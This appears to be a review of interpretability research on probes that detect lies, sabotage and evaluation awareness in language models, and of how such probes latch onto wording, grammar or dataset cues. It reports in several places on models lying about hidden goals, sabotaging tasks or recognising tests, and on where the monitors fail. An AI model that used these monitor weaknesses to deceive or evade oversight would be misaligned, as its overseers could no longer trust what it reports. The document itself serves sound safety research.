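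The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because its training data included questions the model was told to answer wrongly. The 0.976 is more impressive, since the probe never saw the role-play prompts during training. Whether the low scores in the second test are errors depends partly on how one defines lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie even when it fits the role, but one could reasonably say that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying. The obedience test avoids this ambiguity because it involves no role.

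Lies a model is instructed to tell can also differ from lies it tells spontaneously. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones. The spontaneous lies were subtle, so part of the drop may have occurred because they were harder to detect, rather than because their form differed.

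### Sparse features over 113 tasks

A probe can take SAE features as input instead of the raw activations. If each feature stood for one concept, the probe might rely on the right concept and ignore the cues that happen to accompany it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations.

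They then asked whether a researcher would benefit from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured it on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they had no advantage over logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

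SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It depended on the English words even though its label, "mentions of living rooms", was sensible. Removing seemingly irrelevant features from the SAE probes improved AUROC on two shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the loss caused by the shift.

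Fomin found a similar gap for Llama, where SAE features scored 0.838 on unfamiliar datasets and raw activations scored 0.912. But in Gemma-3-27B the SAE probe did better, averaging 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%. Sparse features therefore sometimes do better than raw activations, but they don't reliably protect against a misleading cue.

### Seeing the confound

Sparse features can still help a researcher notice what a probe has learned. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. A single feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, although the feature fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. This difference was especially easy to use because the probe read only the last token.

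An ordinary probe could have revealed the same problem. When the researchers ran the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE saves some work because public dictionaries already have labels, but those labels can be wrong. One feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly had a label about the names of researchers. The SAE can also split a probe's decision into several cues, while an ordinary probe shows only their mixture.

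Sparse features have a clearer advantage in a case involving grammar. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels. The majority answer from three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. On those sentences, the feature agreed with the majority answer much more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. The regression had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes, which a single feature has little freedom to do.

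Finding misleading features doesn't remove their influence. Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn. The retention of feature $j$ is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. A low value means that the feature's usefulness depends on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% in Llama and 44% in Gemma had a retention of 0.5 or less. Yet removing all 14 of these features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, because the remaining features carried much of the same information.

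### Grammatical templates and subjects in the model itself

In the examples so far, form and concept have coincided because of how researchers chose their data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, show that a language model can also learn to connect the two. They study syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model trained on many geography questions with this template might learn to treat the template itself as a sign of geography.

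To test this, they trained OLMo-2 models further on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact had its own template. The wording was neutral, so only the template indicated the subject. They then asked the models for the same facts in the usual template and in one from another subject. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Template from another subject |
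|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Changing the template caused a large drop even though the fact was the same. Replacing words with their antonyms had little effect as long as the template stayed, so the model's answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two things it linked. But random words in the same template did not work, so the template alone was not enough. The paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of this experiment. The models seem to have learned a combination of template and plausible wording.

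Evidence from ordinary training data is weaker. On a sentiment task that was part of its training, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with synonyms in familiar templates and 0.48 in unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that fails on a prompt will tend to fail on a close variant too, so some of this drop would appear even if the model had learned no link between grammar and subject.

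If a model does make such links, balanced data can't fully solve the problem for probes. Suppose that rephrasing a medical question as a command makes the model itself treat it as less medical. A probe for medical topics would give a lower score, which would correctly reflect the model's state. To distinguish this from a faulty probe, a researcher would also have to check whether the model's answers change.

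### Random labels and simpler classifiers

A common check on a probe is the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real one:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

A probe powerful enough to memorise anything will do well on both the real labels and the random ones, so its selectivity will be low. The part-of-speech study used random tags to detect such probes. But as in the search for single features, shuffled labels only rule out chance, so a probe that relies only on grammar will easily pass this test.

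A probe for evaluation awareness can beat several baselines and still may be tracking word choice. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported an AUROC of 0.816 for their probe, compared with 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a word-counting classifier scored 0.993 on the same test set, and 0.515 with shuffled labels. Words like "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use.

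The word counter was trained on the test set's labels, while the probe was trained on separate data. The word counter's score shows that wording is enough to separate the two classes, but it doesn't show that the probe relied on wording. For a suspected grammatical cue, a more specific baseline would be a classifier given only the sequence of parts of speech. If that classifier matched the probe's score, the test set couldn't show that the probe had learned anything beyond grammar.

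### Balanced training data

Balancing or paraphrasing the training data addresses the cause if the researcher changes both classes in the same way. If a language model paraphrases only the harmless texts, the model's style becomes a new cue. The researcher also has to know which cues to balance. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for particular confounds, including obedience, but it scored 0.171 when both replies followed the role-play prompt, so it must have relied on some other cue.

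A probe built from closely matched pairs can still learn a narrow cue, such as particular wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic, which differed only in wording that suggested a test or ordinary use. It argued that such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël kept the task text identical and varied that wording, using six ways to suggest a test and six to suggest ordinary use. Directions built from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37.

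The choice of wording could reverse the conclusion about whether larger models score higher. In four Qwen models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the 36 combinations. By Noël's more favourable estimate, a reliable comparison between models would need about nine wordings. Adding more tasks with the same wording would hardly help.

### Testing on forms the probe has not seen

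Leaving out whole datasets, as Fomin did, gives a more realistic score than a random split, but the left-out data must differ in form from the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two, with 12 facts per subject. The AUROC was 1.000, but the lies in all three subjects used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

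Researchers can also change what the probe reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed each user message with a short instruction to classify it, and probed the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised average AUROC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training. In Llama, the gain was 3.8 points with the classes "malicious" and "benign" and 3.6 with the meaningless classes "A" and "B". Instructing the model only to read the message carefully did not help. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe now detects harmfulness itself, and the similar gains from the two sets of classes are a good reason not to assume that it does.

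### Removing a grammatical direction

If a researcher knows the direction $u$ that separates commands from questions, with length 1, they can remove it from every vector before training:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the grammar direction works well if it is perpendicular to the harm direction. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing grammar leaves 80% of the length of the harm direction, and at 0.9 it leaves only 44%. Grammar may also occupy several directions, in which case a new probe can still detect it from the remaining ones.

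Fomin tried a broader version, removing the 16 directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The directions that identified datasets evidently also carried information about attacks. Six other remedies, including reweighting the examples, did not close the gap either, and the largest improvement was 0.7 points.

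### Probes that held up across forms

Some probes transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but a probe trained on a less common kind of lying scored about 0.28 on them. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe, a plain logistic regression with a small change to its training data, scored at least 0.900 in both role-play tests on all three models.

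*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports probes that detect sabotage in long transcripts and detect when models lie about a hidden goal, a setting where earlier probes had failed. The researchers trained the probes on an unusually diverse set of falsehoods, but they also used a more complex probe that can combine information from every layer and token position, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

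Model size may also matter. On the role-play scenarios, the best smaller-model probe scored 0.706, while an earlier probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964, perhaps because larger models represent truth more clearly. Training the same kind of probe on models of several sizes would test this explanation.
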